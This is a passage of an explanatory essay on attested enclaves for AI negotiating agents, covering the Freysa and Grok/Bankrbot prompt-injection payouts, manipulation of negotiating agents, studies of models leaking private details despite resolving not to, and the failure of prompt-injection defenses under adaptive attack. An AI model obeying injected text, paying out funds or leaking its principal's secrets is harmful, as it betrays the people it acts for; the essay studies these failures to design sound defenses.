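The rule holds whatever the two agents write to each other. The buyer's agent may have a hostile prompt that the seller has never seen, but the buyer still receives nothing without a deal. In the open-source games, a hidden prompt could undo cooperation because it could change the program's move. Here it can change how the agent bargains, but not what leaves the enclave afterwards.

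But the six lines call much longer code that runs the negotiation, and the guarantee fails if that code gives an agent any other way to send the secret out. A buyer's agent with web search could put the secret into a search query. An agent that calls a model through an outside service, as Jin and colleagues' agent did, would send the secret to that service with every call. Both agents' models therefore have to run inside enclaves. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes this as practical for open models that an operator runs locally. For agents that use a large provider's model, the provider would have to change its serving systems, which is typically infeasible.

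The time at which a session ends can also leak information, though less of it. The buyer could tell its agent to exit after ten minutes if the invention uses lithium and after twenty if it doesn't. The buyer then learns one fact without paying, and can learn another if the seller allows a second session. The program can close this channel by making every session last the same length of time, but only if its developers anticipated the leak.

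The rule also doesn't ensure a good deal. If both agents accept a price of 0.01, the program releases the secret for that amount. In the model, the secret and its value are the same number, and a seller can't show more value than it has. But a real seller's agent shows a document, which may describe an invention that doesn't work. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on agents being able to judge an invention accurately enough.

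The document might also contain a prompt injection, which is outside text that a language model treats as an instruction against its operator's wishes. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individuals, includes deception and prompt injection among the counterparty's tactics. It concludes that reaching an agreement does not prove that an agent represented its principal faithfully.

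Finally, the program deletes only the enclave's copy of the secret. The inventor still has the original and could later sell it to a rival. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes a hypothetical pill that erases chosen memories, and in its version of the sale the buyer can require the seller to take the pill too. An enclave can do something similar to a software agent, but it can't erase the memories of the agent's principal.

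Schlegel and Sun show that verifiable forgetting would be useful even when nobody is selling a secret. In an example they credit to Wei Dai, a shop offers the same product to one customer on two days. The customer values the product at the same amount each day, and that amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shop that remembers the customer charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second day it charges 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. The customer anticipates this and buys on the first day only if the product is worth at least 0.6 to them, so the shop earns 0.45 on average. A shop that forgets charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average. But the shop gains from forgetting only if the customer believes it has no other record of the first sale, and attesting one program can't establish that.

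### How large a secret the hardware can protect

Enclaves sometimes fail, so Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among several providers. Any k of them can reconstruct it together, while a smaller group learns nothing. Because k providers could still collude, the researchers also model when collusion would be profitable.

Suppose each provider's breach has a probability p of being noticed, independently of the others. All k breaches go unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of detection is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Each colluder gets ω/k if nobody notices and suffers a penalty C if somebody does. Collusion doesn't pay as long as

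(1 − p)^k · ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^k) · C.

Solving for ω gives the largest value that the scheme protects:

Φ = k(1 − (1 − p)^k)C / (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.5, one provider can protect a secret worth up to C, two can protect up to 6C, and three up to 21C. The limit rises this fast because each extra colluder reduces everyone's share and makes detection more likely.

The inequality in the paper's main text contains a misprint. It gives p^k as the probability of detection, but p^k is the probability that all k breaches are noticed. With p = 0.5, the misprinted version would put the limit at 0.67C for two providers and 0.43C for three, so adding a provider would make the secret less safe. The formula for Φ next to it and the condition in the appendix are correct. Stephenson and colleagues had not posted a corrected version by February 2026.

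The assumption that breaches are detected independently is more doubtful than the algebra. Cloud providers buy their processors from the same few manufacturers, so a technique that leaves no trace on one provider's machines will probably leave none on another's. In the extreme case, either all the breaches are detected or none are, and the probability of detection stays at p however many providers collude. The limit is then kpC/(1 − p), which for p = 0.5 is 2C with two providers and 3C with three.

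Detection can also be slow. In 2022, platforms with known vulnerabilities still passed attestation as trusted months after the flaws became public, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

The paper's appendix departs from independence in the other direction by assuming that large conspiracies are more conspicuous, because more people can talk. It replaces the exponent k with k^γ for some γ above 1. Stephenson and colleagues use this to make a rough estimate of the most valuable secret the providers can protect. They assume that any three of five providers can reconstruct the secret, p is 0.005, and γ is 2, so three colluders face a 4.4 percent chance of detection. They set the penalty C at $7.5 billion, one provider's share of all future profits from an industry with $15 billion in yearly revenue. With these values, the providers can protect a secret worth up to about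 $1.03 billion.

Stephenson and colleagues call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the limit is very sensitive to them. If the three breaches are detected independently (γ = 1), the same numbers give a limit of about $340 million. If they are detected together or not at all, the limit is about $113 million. Both figures are for a single secret. Providers that hosted a hundred such negotiations could steal all hundred secrets for the same penalty, so the limit should apply to the combined value of all the secrets they hold at once.

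The scheme has two further problems. First, the penalty deters a provider that could lose its confidential-computing business, but it doesn't deter an outside thief, who has no such business. The TEE.fail attack, for example, produces valid attestations from compromised machines and requires physical access to a machine but not the provider's consent. Second, the buyer's agent has to read the secret to bargain over it. If one enclave puts the pieces together, a thief needs to break only that enclave, and with k = 1 the formula gives about $38 million. Stephenson and colleagues mention multi-party computation, which can work on the pieces without combining them, but it would slow down a large language model enormously.

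### Agents that pay the wrong price

The bargaining formula assumes that the agents make no mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues also consider a buyer's agent that tries to pay θω but adds a random error, equally likely to be anything between −E and E. The seller's agent rejects any payment below θω, so a negative error ends the negotiation. A positive error makes the buyer overpay by E/2 on average.

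The average secret is worth 0.5. If the buyer's agent made no errors, the buyer would keep an average of (1 − θ)/2, which is 0.2 at θ = 0.6. The average overpayment reaches 0.2 when E is 0.4, and if E is larger, the buyer would do better to stay out of the enclave.

A budget cap lets the buyer tolerate larger errors. Suppose the agent can never pay more than 0.6, the correct price for the most valuable secret possible. The correct price for a valuable secret is close to the cap, so there is little room to overpay. With the cap, the buyer breaks even at E = 0.6 instead of 0.4. The buyer can set this cap without knowing anything about the particular secret.

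Stephenson and colleagues conclude that caps and acceptance thresholds preserve most of the efficiency gains, which seems too optimistic. Half of all errors are negative, and even the smallest negative error ends a deal. In the earlier example, if the buyer's agent offered 0.349 instead of 0.35, the deal would fail and the seller would get 0.2. The buyer could tell its agent to aim slightly high, but by the paper's calculation, which assumes errors of up to 2θ, this benefits the buyer only if θ is below one half. The bargaining formula puts θ above one half whenever α is positive. A more sensible fix would be for the seller's agent to accept offers that are slightly too low, although buyers might then make such offers on purpose.

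The analysis also assumes that errors average out to zero, which is not true of errors the counterparty causes. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which language-model negotiators accepted unfavorable offers and remained vulnerable to adversarial persuasion. If a clever seller could always talk a buyer's agent into paying the full 0.6, the buyer would lose 0.1 per deal on average. The cap would still keep the loss from growing. That matters for an agent like Freysa, which a user talked into paying out its money even though its code was public.

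A persuasive seller's agent would also benefit from knowing the most the buyer will pay. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out that a negotiator's offers reveal its private limit even if it never states it, and that no cryptography prevents this inference. The paper's remedy is to randomize the offers, which reduced the accuracy of an adversary's guesses by 43 to 50 percent. Deleting the session keeps the seller from learning the buyer's budget afterwards, but the seller's agent can still use what it infers during the session.

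An agent can be persuaded to exceed a cap that appears only in its prompt. The buyer is better off putting the cap in the wrapper, or giving the agent access to no more money than the cap.

### Do language models use the protection?

In the theory, the seller's agent discloses everything once it is in the enclave. Bottazzi and Park began to doubt that language models would do this when they ran a trial with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. In some games, the models could negotiate under NDAI rules, which kept their plans secret if they failed to reach a pact. Bottazzi and Park expected more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones, sent fewer messages, and played more selfishly.

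Bottazzi and Park report the direction of these effects but not their size. They suspect the models did not recognize that they were protected. Alternatively, deleting failed talks may also remove the informal understandings they leave behind, which would make the weaker alliances a real effect of the rules.

They then ran a simpler experiment. A seller's agent received one message from a buyer's agent asking for the full technical details of an invention. They explained the NDAI idea in the seller agent's prompt and told the agent to balance progress on the deal against the risk of leaks. Ten models each handled ten inventions under four conditions, with five runs per combination, for 2,000 runs in total.

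The prompt in the first condition stated that there was no enclave and that messages might leak. In the second, it stated that the agent was running in an enclave. The other two conditions added an attestation-checking tool that the agent had to call before answering. The tool reported a pass in one condition and a failure in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 compared each reply with a list of the invention's proprietary details and scored the disclosure from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

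| Mean disclosure | Told: no enclave | Told: enclave | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All ten models** | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
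| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |

On average, a passing attestation added 0.023 to the effect of the bare claim. The average is small because seven models disclosed more after a pass and three disclosed less, and these large changes mostly cancelled out. Without GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose disclosure fell most, the average after a pass rises from 0.39 to 0.54.

Those two models disclosed nothing in at least half of their runs with a passing attestation. It would be odd for evidence of security to make a model disclose less, and some models may instead be answering differently because they made a tool call. The passing condition also added a tool and an instruction to use it, and the experiment had no control condition in which a tool returned something irrelevant.

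Bottazzi and Park also computed an index, from −1 to 1, of how much a model's disclosure depends on the passing attestation relative to the bare claim. It ranged from −0.81 for GPT-4o to 0.97 for Grok 3. The index measures proportions, so a model can score high even when the attestation has only a small effect on how much it discloses. Grok 3 scored high because the bare claim hardly changed its behavior, and its disclosure was only 0.281 even after a pass.

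The failing attestation had a more consistent effect. All ten models disclosed less than they did with the bare claim, from 40 percent less (Claude Opus 4.6) to 99 percent less (Grok 4). Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. The first half of that conclusion is somewhat overstated, because GPT-5.2 still disclosed 44 percent of the details after the check failed, and 59 percent when it was told outright in its prompt that there was no enclave. In the theory, the seller should disclose nothing in either case.

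The experiment has other limits. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the ten models under test. Disclosure is an imperfect measure of whether a model believes it is safe, since a cautious negotiator might hold back details until it hears a price. The experiment also didn't use a real enclave. Bottazzi and Park explain that nobody outside a real one could read the agent's reply to score it. One way around this would be to run the judge inside the enclave too and release only the score.

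No replication seems to have appeared. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, trade, bargain and bid in auctions. The paper varies what they know about their counterparties through the prompt, so it doesn't test how they respond to an enclave's attestation.

### Who checks the signature

In the passing condition, the tool returned a short record with fields such as "verified" and "measurement_match" set to "true". The record was fixed text, and no code had checked anything. The model received the record as text in its context, just as it received the sentence stating that it was in an enclave, so anyone able to write a false sentence into the prompt could also have faked the tool's answer.

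The different responses to a pass and a failure are partly reasonable. An operator who wanted to trick the agent into disclosing a secret would make the tool report a pass, so the agent would see a pass whether or not the setup was honest. Such an operator would have no reason to fake a failure. A careful agent should therefore react strongly to a failure and only mildly to a pass. GPT-5.2 was right to treat the passing attestation as little better than the bare claim, but it trusted the bare claim too much.

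Real verification is a computation, which *Modelling Trust and Trusted Systems* (2026) breaks down into checking that the signature is valid, that the measurement is the expected one, and that the claim is fresh. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) emphasizes that in the architecture of Birkholz and colleagues, the verifier does this work and the relying party only uses the result. That paper's title refers to a flaw in an existing verifier's freshness check, so even dedicated software can get this wrong. A language model that reads "verified: true" is at best a relying party, and in the experiment it had no verifier to rely on.

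A genuine verification tool doesn't fully solve the problem if it runs on the machine being verified. A dishonest operator who controls that machine can replace the tool or change its answer before the agent reads it, and the agent can't check from outside its own environment.

The inventor can use ordinary software on their own computer to verify the enclave before the secret goes in, and send nothing if the check fails. The seller's agent then has no secret to leak, so it doesn't matter that GPT-5.2 would have disclosed almost half of it. Withholding the secret is also safer than relying on an agent's decision not to reveal it. *AgentTell* (2026) examined web-browsing agents that had learned something private about their user and then had to make choices on another website. In 1,383 sessions the agent noted that it would not share the information, but in 784 of them (57 percent) it revealed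 the information anyway. One agent resolved not to mention the user's subscription plan, then revealed it by opening the help guide for that plan.

Moving the check to the inventor's computer doesn't stop the agent from being too cautious, which also leaves the inventor worse off. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed only a quarter of the details even after a passing attestation. If a quarter of the details carries a quarter of the value, the seller in the earlier example would end up with 0.24 instead of 0.35. But the prompt told the agent to weigh the risk of leaks itself. An inventor whose own software has verified the enclave could instead instruct the agent to disclose everything, and Bottazzi and Park did not test how the models respond to that instruction.

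## Freysa: an agent with public code that was talked into paying

An agent that bargains has to read the other side's messages, which can contain anything. In November 2024, a public game put an agent called Freysa in this position with real money. Its developers gave it control of a prize pool in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and let anyone pay to send it messages. Freysa's language model could call one tool that paid the whole pool to the sender and another that refused. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), its instructions were never to send the money, whatever anyone said, and they stated that this rule could not change.

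Players posed as security auditors or made emotional appeals, and the first 481 messages failed. The 482nd, from a user called p0pular.eth, told the model that the payout tool handled incoming money and offered a $100 donation. The model called the tool to accept the donation, which sent the player the entire pool of $47,316.05. By then, 195 people had taken part.

The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78 percent more, up to a cap of $4,500. The Decoder's *Hacker wins $47,000 by tricking AI chatbot with smart prompting* reports that fees reached $4,500, but the game ended at the 482nd message, which by the formula should have cost 10 × 1.0078^481, or about $420. The price would have reached the cap only after nearly 790 messages. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, gives the final price as $444.36, and The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*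 gives $449.22. Players paid in ether, so changes in its dollar price probably explain the small differences.

The rising fee did little to deter attackers, because 70 percent of each fee was added to the prize. At the end, the prize was about 106 times the fee, so a message with more than a 1 percent chance of winning was worth the fee.

### What attestation would have added

Willison is skeptical of such challenges when the prompt is hidden, but notes that anyone could inspect Freysa's prompt and source code. The players could therefore already read what a careful counterparty would want to read before relying on an attestation. An attestation could have confirmed that the developers were running that code and weren't secretly steering the replies, but the players would have learned nothing new from it about how the model would respond to them.

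Alea Research says Freysa uses enclaves to prove that nobody manipulates its decisions behind the scenes, though it is unclear whether the November game ran in an enclave. Either way, the winner didn't need to tamper with anything. *Freysa*, a later account of the project's design by the blogger onchainlu, lists prompt manipulation as the weakness that the games exposed.

In the earlier notation, an agent computes r = f(x, s), where s is the operator's private input. Attestation fixes f, but the counterparty chooses part of the input x. A guarantee that Freysa never pays would have to hold for every x a player could send, and the 481 refusals are evidence about only 481 inputs. ForkLog reports that Freysa's replies also depended on all earlier players' messages. The input that finally worked was therefore a long message history written by many people, which nobody could have tested in advance.

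The midpoint agent is much easier to check because the other side can send it only a number. If asks are whole numbers from 0 to 200, there are 201 possible inputs, and a tester can try them all. But there are about 10^143 possible 100-character messages, even using only lower-case letters and spaces.

Players also won Freysa's next two games, which paid $12,920 and $20,843. In the third game, the developers hid the prompt at first and revealed it over seven days. The players' win is only weak evidence against hiding the prompt as a defense, because the goal was to get Freysa to say "I love you", which is easier than making it break a rule.

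### A transfer ordered in Morse code

Freysa's attacker wrote to the agent directly, but in May 2026 an attacker took a larger sum from a payment agent, Bankrbot, by going through another company's chatbot. Bankrbot trades crypto tokens for users of the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of these wallets belongs to the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

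CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest account. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, which Grok translated in a public reply. The translation was a payment order addressed to Bankrbot, which treated it as a valid instruction from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker. The original post has since been deleted, so its exact wording is unconfirmed.

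CryptoSlate values the tokens at roughly $155,000 to $200,000. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026), a post for a company that sells security tests for AI agents, values them at $150,000 to $174,000. Bankr's developer said that 80 percent of the funds came back. According to Rivera Campos, this happened only after holders of the token had found out the attacker's real identity.

The accounts also disagree about how Grok's wallet got a membership token that expanded what the wallet could do. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found it there, while Rivera Campos and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* report that the attacker sent it. If the attacker sent it, they chose some of the agent's permissions as well as its input.

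Both programs may have worked as designed. Grok translated a text, and Bankrbot executed a properly formatted order, so attestations of both could have been valid. The mistake was to let Grok's public replies authorize payments when any stranger could influence those replies.

An earlier version of Bankr's agent guarded against this with a hard-coded rule to ignore Grok's replies, but the developers did not carry the rule over when they rewrote the agent. Even if Bankr had published measurements, somebody would have had to compare the source code of the two versions to notice that the rule was missing. The developers have since added a stronger block.

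### Manipulation in negotiations

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of such attacks in bargaining, a competition with 253 participants from more than 50 countries. Each participant wrote a prompt for a negotiating agent. The agents then played a round-robin of about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease, and a job offer. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini with the same standard instructions about the exercise, so attesting the agents without their prompts could have produced identical measurements for all of them.

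The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection. Commands embedded in its messages got the other agent to reveal what it was prepared to offer, and it then pushed back on any worse offer. In the midpoint sale, a seller who learned the buyer's limit this way could ask for 100, get it, and take the whole gain of 40. The agent's prompt also used a well-known pressure tactic from a negotiation handbook, so we can't tell how much of its success came from the injection alone.

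The other agents rated this one among the worst 4 percent to deal with. The competition's ranking counted those ratings, so the agent did not win overall. The winner prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and had safeguards to keep the other side from extracting the plan. The winner reached a deal 81 percent of the time and was in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. Bad ratings would matter less to a seller who expects to meet each buyer only once.

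GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and stronger models resist crude attacks much better. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants and building contractors. Businesses could put fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or one of two kinds of prompt injection into their descriptions. The researchers counted how many of a possible three payments went to the manipulative business.

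These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, but the stronger injection raised the average to 1.6 payments in the restaurant market. Injection often made GPT-4o and two small open models send every payment to the attacker.

However, an agent can resist injection and still be easy to influence. All the models strongly favored the first proposal, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. In some conditions Sonnet 4.5, the model most resistant to manipulation, took the first offer every time. A seller can exploit this by replying quickly, without writing anything deceptive, so a filter for malicious text would not catch it. The order and timing of messages are also part of x.

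In a follow-up, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, the same group (Huang, Payne and colleagues) looked for arguments that a human would dismiss as absurd. They had a model generate about 30,000 bargaining strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles, some on subjects far from trade, such as neural-network mathematics. A buyer's agent used these strategies on a seller's agent that had ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer. Selling a bean below $4 counts as a loss, since the seller would do better not to sell.

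When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds without special strategies, neither side took a loss. With the strategies, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5 percent of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2 percent, and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1 percent. A counterparty can often try again. If each attempt independently succeeds 0.5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63 percent. The 0.5 percent rate is also an average over many strategies, and a real attacker would reuse the ones that worked.

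Most of the models in these experiments are at least a year old, so the latest ones may well have lower loss rates. But even a rate of 0.01 percent would apply only to the attacks somebody tried, so it wouldn't guarantee how a model behaves on every input.

### How defenses have held up

Developers can train a model to ignore outside instructions, add a warning to the prompt, or filter the model's messages. These defenses do well against a fixed list of attacks but much worse against an attacker who adapts to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) recounts an earlier test of twelve published defenses, most of which had reported attack success near zero. Attackers who adapted to the defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. The paper argues that confidence in newer defenses is premature because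 their developers also tested them against fixed attacks.

*AutoDojo* (2026) reduces the work of adaptive testing by having a language model rewrite an attack a limited number of times. PIGuard, a filter built to recognize injections, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28 percent of the rewritten attacks succeeded. *AutoDojo* tested ten defenses, and those that restrict the system around the model were among the ones that still gave some protection. Attacks also worked considerably better when the user's request was vague. This is a problem for negotiation, where a principal may ask only for "a good price".

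Better models have not eliminated prompt injection, partly because attackers can use them too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) finds that stronger models also write more complex injections, and concludes that the problem is "quite far from solved" despite near-perfect scores on some benchmarks. It recommends several layers of defense instead of relying on the model's own resistance.

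*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers the clearest comparison. It tested nine defensive setups with more than 20,000 attacks, using an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check in ordinary application code, which inspected each reply before it was sent, held up, letting through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret, the first two within ten rounds.

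This result may not fully apply to a negotiator's secrets. Code can easily search a reply for a password or the number 100. It is much harder to write code that catches "I could go a little above 95", from which the seller would learn nearly as much.

### A cap the model can't change

As with the buyer's budget in NDAI, a cap is safer in the wrapper than in the prompt. Suppose a language model bargains for the buyer in the midpoint sale, where honest bidding gives a price of 80. If the payment tool rejects any amount above 100, manipulation can raise the price to at most 100. The buyer may lose its gain of 20 but won't pay more than the item is worth.

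This limit holds for every input because the seller's text can affect the payment only through the amount the model passes to the tool, and the tool compares that amount with 100 before paying.

Freysa's code set no limit on payments. Its only rule against paying was in the prompt, and its tool could pay out the whole pool. In the coffee-bean experiment, every loss would have been prevented if the seller's code had refused any price below $4. For Bankrbot, CryptoSlate recommends spending limits and lists of approved recipients, enforced by code outside the language model. Bankr's documentation already described recipient lists, and account owners could already switch off orders that came from replies on X.

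The code has to limit the agent's total spending as well as each payment, because a seller who talks the agent into paying twice under a cap of 100 can get 200. It also has to store the total across sessions, which an enclave without persistent storage can't do by itself. The simplest fix is to give the agent a wallet that contains only 100.

The payment also has to depend on delivery. Otherwise the agent could spend 100 of the buyer's money and get nothing. NDAI's release rule does this for secrets by exchanging the secret and the payment together, but the enclave can't inspect a physical item. For a digital item, code may be able to confirm that a file arrived but not whether it is any good.

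There is a tension between verifying a cap and keeping it private. If the number 100 appears in the published source, the seller will read it and ask for 100. The buyer can avoid this by publishing only the code that enforces a cap and loading the number privately afterwards. The measurement then doesn't cover the number, but that hardly matters to the buyer, who chose it. The seller learns only that a cap exists. (An operator can abuse private inputs of this kind in other ways, but here it would only be cheating itself.)

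### Keeping the other side's text out of the plan

A cap limits the damage after the seller has manipulated the model. Other designs try to stop outside text from controlling the agent. CaMeL, from 2025, is the best-known example. One language model sees only the principal's request and writes a plan for it in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts information from the outside text but can't call any tools. Ordinary code then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks that data against a set of rules before every tool call.

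*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that this works without changing the model or having to recognize the wording of an attack, so it handles new attacks better. If the plan pays a particular seller once, a message from that seller can't add a second payment or make the agent email its files to someone. In the Grok case, a rule that text from strangers can never authorize a payment would have blocked the transfer, as long as the software still labeled the text as a stranger's after Grok translated it.

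This protects the steps of the plan, but the outside text can still supply false data for those steps. Suppose the buyer's plan in the midpoint sale is to read the seller's ask, compute the midpoint, and pay if the ask is at most 100. A seller asking 60 could hide an instruction that makes the second model report 100 instead. But the seller could have got the same price by openly asking for 100, so the seller gains nothing from the attack.

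The guarantee also depends on the software that runs the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that some Python features, such as letting a program inspect and alter itself, make it hard to analyze a plan in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information can flow. The guarantee also depends on the rules someone writes. A rule that permits email to any address, for example, leaves an obvious route for secrets to leak.

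Restricting how outside text can influence an agent reduces its usefulness most in tasks where it must decide what to do next based on what it reads, such as bargaining. If the seller explains that the item comes with a warranty, a good negotiator may raise its offer. A strict rule that outside text must not affect the amount would prevent this. A looser rule could let the text affect the amount up to a cap, but then a manipulative seller could again push the price to the cap.

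Two firms can avoid some of this trade-off by agreeing that their agents will exchange only prices, delivery dates, and choices from a fixed list of contract terms, with code on each side rejecting everything else. Each firm could then check the other's attested wrapper to confirm that it blocks incoming free text before it reaches the model. The agents would miss deals that depend on an argument or an unusual offer, so the firms' staff would have to negotiate those.

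## Proof-of-guardrail: what the operator can still change

Two firms that agree to filter their agents' messages each need evidence that the other's filter is running. Jin and colleagues built a system called proof-of-guardrail that supplies this evidence. A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls against a safety rule. The developer of an online agent can advertise a guardrail without running it, and users cannot tell. Jin and colleagues wanted to expose such developers without forcing honest ones to publish their agents.

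### A filter the developer can't skip

The public part of the system is an enclave image that contains a small Linux system, the guardrail and a wrapper. The hardware measures this image at startup, before the wrapper loads the developer's private agent. The agent in the experiments was an OpenClaw bot, an open-source agent that can run tools and chat on platforms such as Telegram. The wrapper runs a local server inside the enclave and makes it the only route to a language model, so the guardrail checks every input, tool call and answer. The wrapper then requests an attestation containing a hash of the user's question x and the answer r, and sends the answer and the attestation to the user.

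Jin and colleagues attacked their own system in three ways. In 10 trials they changed a line of the guardrail's code, and each time the measurement no longer matched. In 100 trials they altered a random byte of the attestation, and signature verification failed every time. In another 100 they altered the answer after the hardware had signed its hash, and the hashes always differed. These results follow from how the cryptography works, so the trials mainly show that the software applies it correctly.

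Running in the enclave slowed the agent and its guardrails by 25 to 38 percent. The paper gives an average of 34 percent, which matches the average for one of its datasets, but the average of all four figures is 30 percent. Producing an attestation took 98 milliseconds and checking one took 5, which is negligible next to the two or three seconds the agent takes to answer.

Jin and colleagues needed a machine that rents for $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month, because a Nitro enclave has to keep the whole system in memory. That is 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary machine, at $0.0104 an hour, but a firm negotiating contracts would hardly notice the expense.

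### What the filter lets through

A valid proof shows that the guardrail ran, but not that it worked. The content filter in the experiments was Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It caught 54 percent of the unsafe examples from a dataset called ToxicChat, and 41 percent of its alarms were false. The other guardrail, a fact-checker called Loki, caught 81 percent of false statements but took 20 seconds.

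Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a developer trying to get past the filter can succeed more often than these averages suggest. The developer can write five versions of an answer that the filter should stop, run each through a private copy of the filter, and have the agent give one that passes. If each version has a 46 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.54^5, or 95 percent. Five versions of one answer aren't really independent, but the developer can try more than five.

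Jin and colleagues warn about this, giving the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users with a valid proof attached. They ask developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety, and they suggest that verifiers insist on guardrails that the community regards as best practice. This should help against careless developers, but a dishonest one can practice getting past a better public filter too.

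The private agent might also bypass the guardrail. If it could run commands inside the enclave, it could send unfiltered text straight to the component that requests attestations and get a genuine signature for it. Jin and colleagues recommend that the wrapper accept only prompts and other non-executable files.

The Telegram demonstration gives a weaker guarantee than the full design because its signed hash covers the answer but not the question. In the sample conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the bot advises against it. A dishonest developer who relays the messages could ask the bot whether it is wise to keep an emergency fund, collect a signed "Yes, absolutely", and show that to the user who asked about the token. The full design prevents this swap by including the question, x, in the hash.

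### Which model answered

The agent's language model and the content filter's model both ran on outside services, so the measurement covered neither model's weights. For Llama Guard, the service was OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' models.

A company that sells access to a model can save money by secretly running a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways a customer might detect this. The hardest substitute to detect is a quantized version of the same model, which stores the weights at lower precision so that it costs less to run and behaves almost the same. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized version did no better than chance. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 and its quantized version 77.8. Asking the model for its name often fails too, because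 the provider can instruct it in the prompt to give a different one.

A statistical comparison of many text samples detected quantization in a larger model. But when the provider used the quantized version for only a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the substitution about 5 percent of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. Log probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to possible next words, are a more sensitive signal, but to use them the customer needs a copy of the weights for comparison and a provider that reveals the log probabilities.

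Later audits suggest that substitution is common in at least one part of the market. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and found that the code behind 187 research papers used 17 of them. They tested 24 model offerings from three popular resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a fingerprint can support a claim of substitution but can't prove it, and they don't extend the result to the other 14 resellers.

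*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost of an audit to a few cents at most. The audit sends the service 250 requests to make trivial choices, such as picking a number or a color. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so the distribution of answers works as a fingerprint, and the test had high detection rates across 240 pairs of models. However, a reseller that recognizes the questions can send just those to the real model. For some models, even a small change to the system prompt makes the test flag the correct model as a substitute. This makes the test a poor fit for a counterparty's negotiating agent, which normally runs under a private prompt.

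Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method works reliably against a determined provider, and that enclaves are the strongest alternative. Recent Nvidia GPUs can run a model inside an enclave. In a test with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, using the enclave reduced total output by less than 3 percent, but users waited 16 percent longer for the first word.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes what such an enclave could sign. The enclave hashes the model's weights once at startup. For each answer, it signs a hash of the system prompt, the inputs, the model and the output, along with a nonce. To save time, the enclave creates a signing key, has the hardware attest that key once, and uses it for every later answer. *Attestable Audit* describes a similar arrangement for secret weights, in which a public, measured server hashes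 whatever weights it loads.

Either design would close the gap in Jin and colleagues' system, but only if the model provider cooperates and someone publishes the expected hash of the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adds that the method works only on certain GPUs and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The paper also reports that the most efficient zero-knowledge proof system it identifies takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as an ordinary deployment takes to process the prompt.

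### The private prompt

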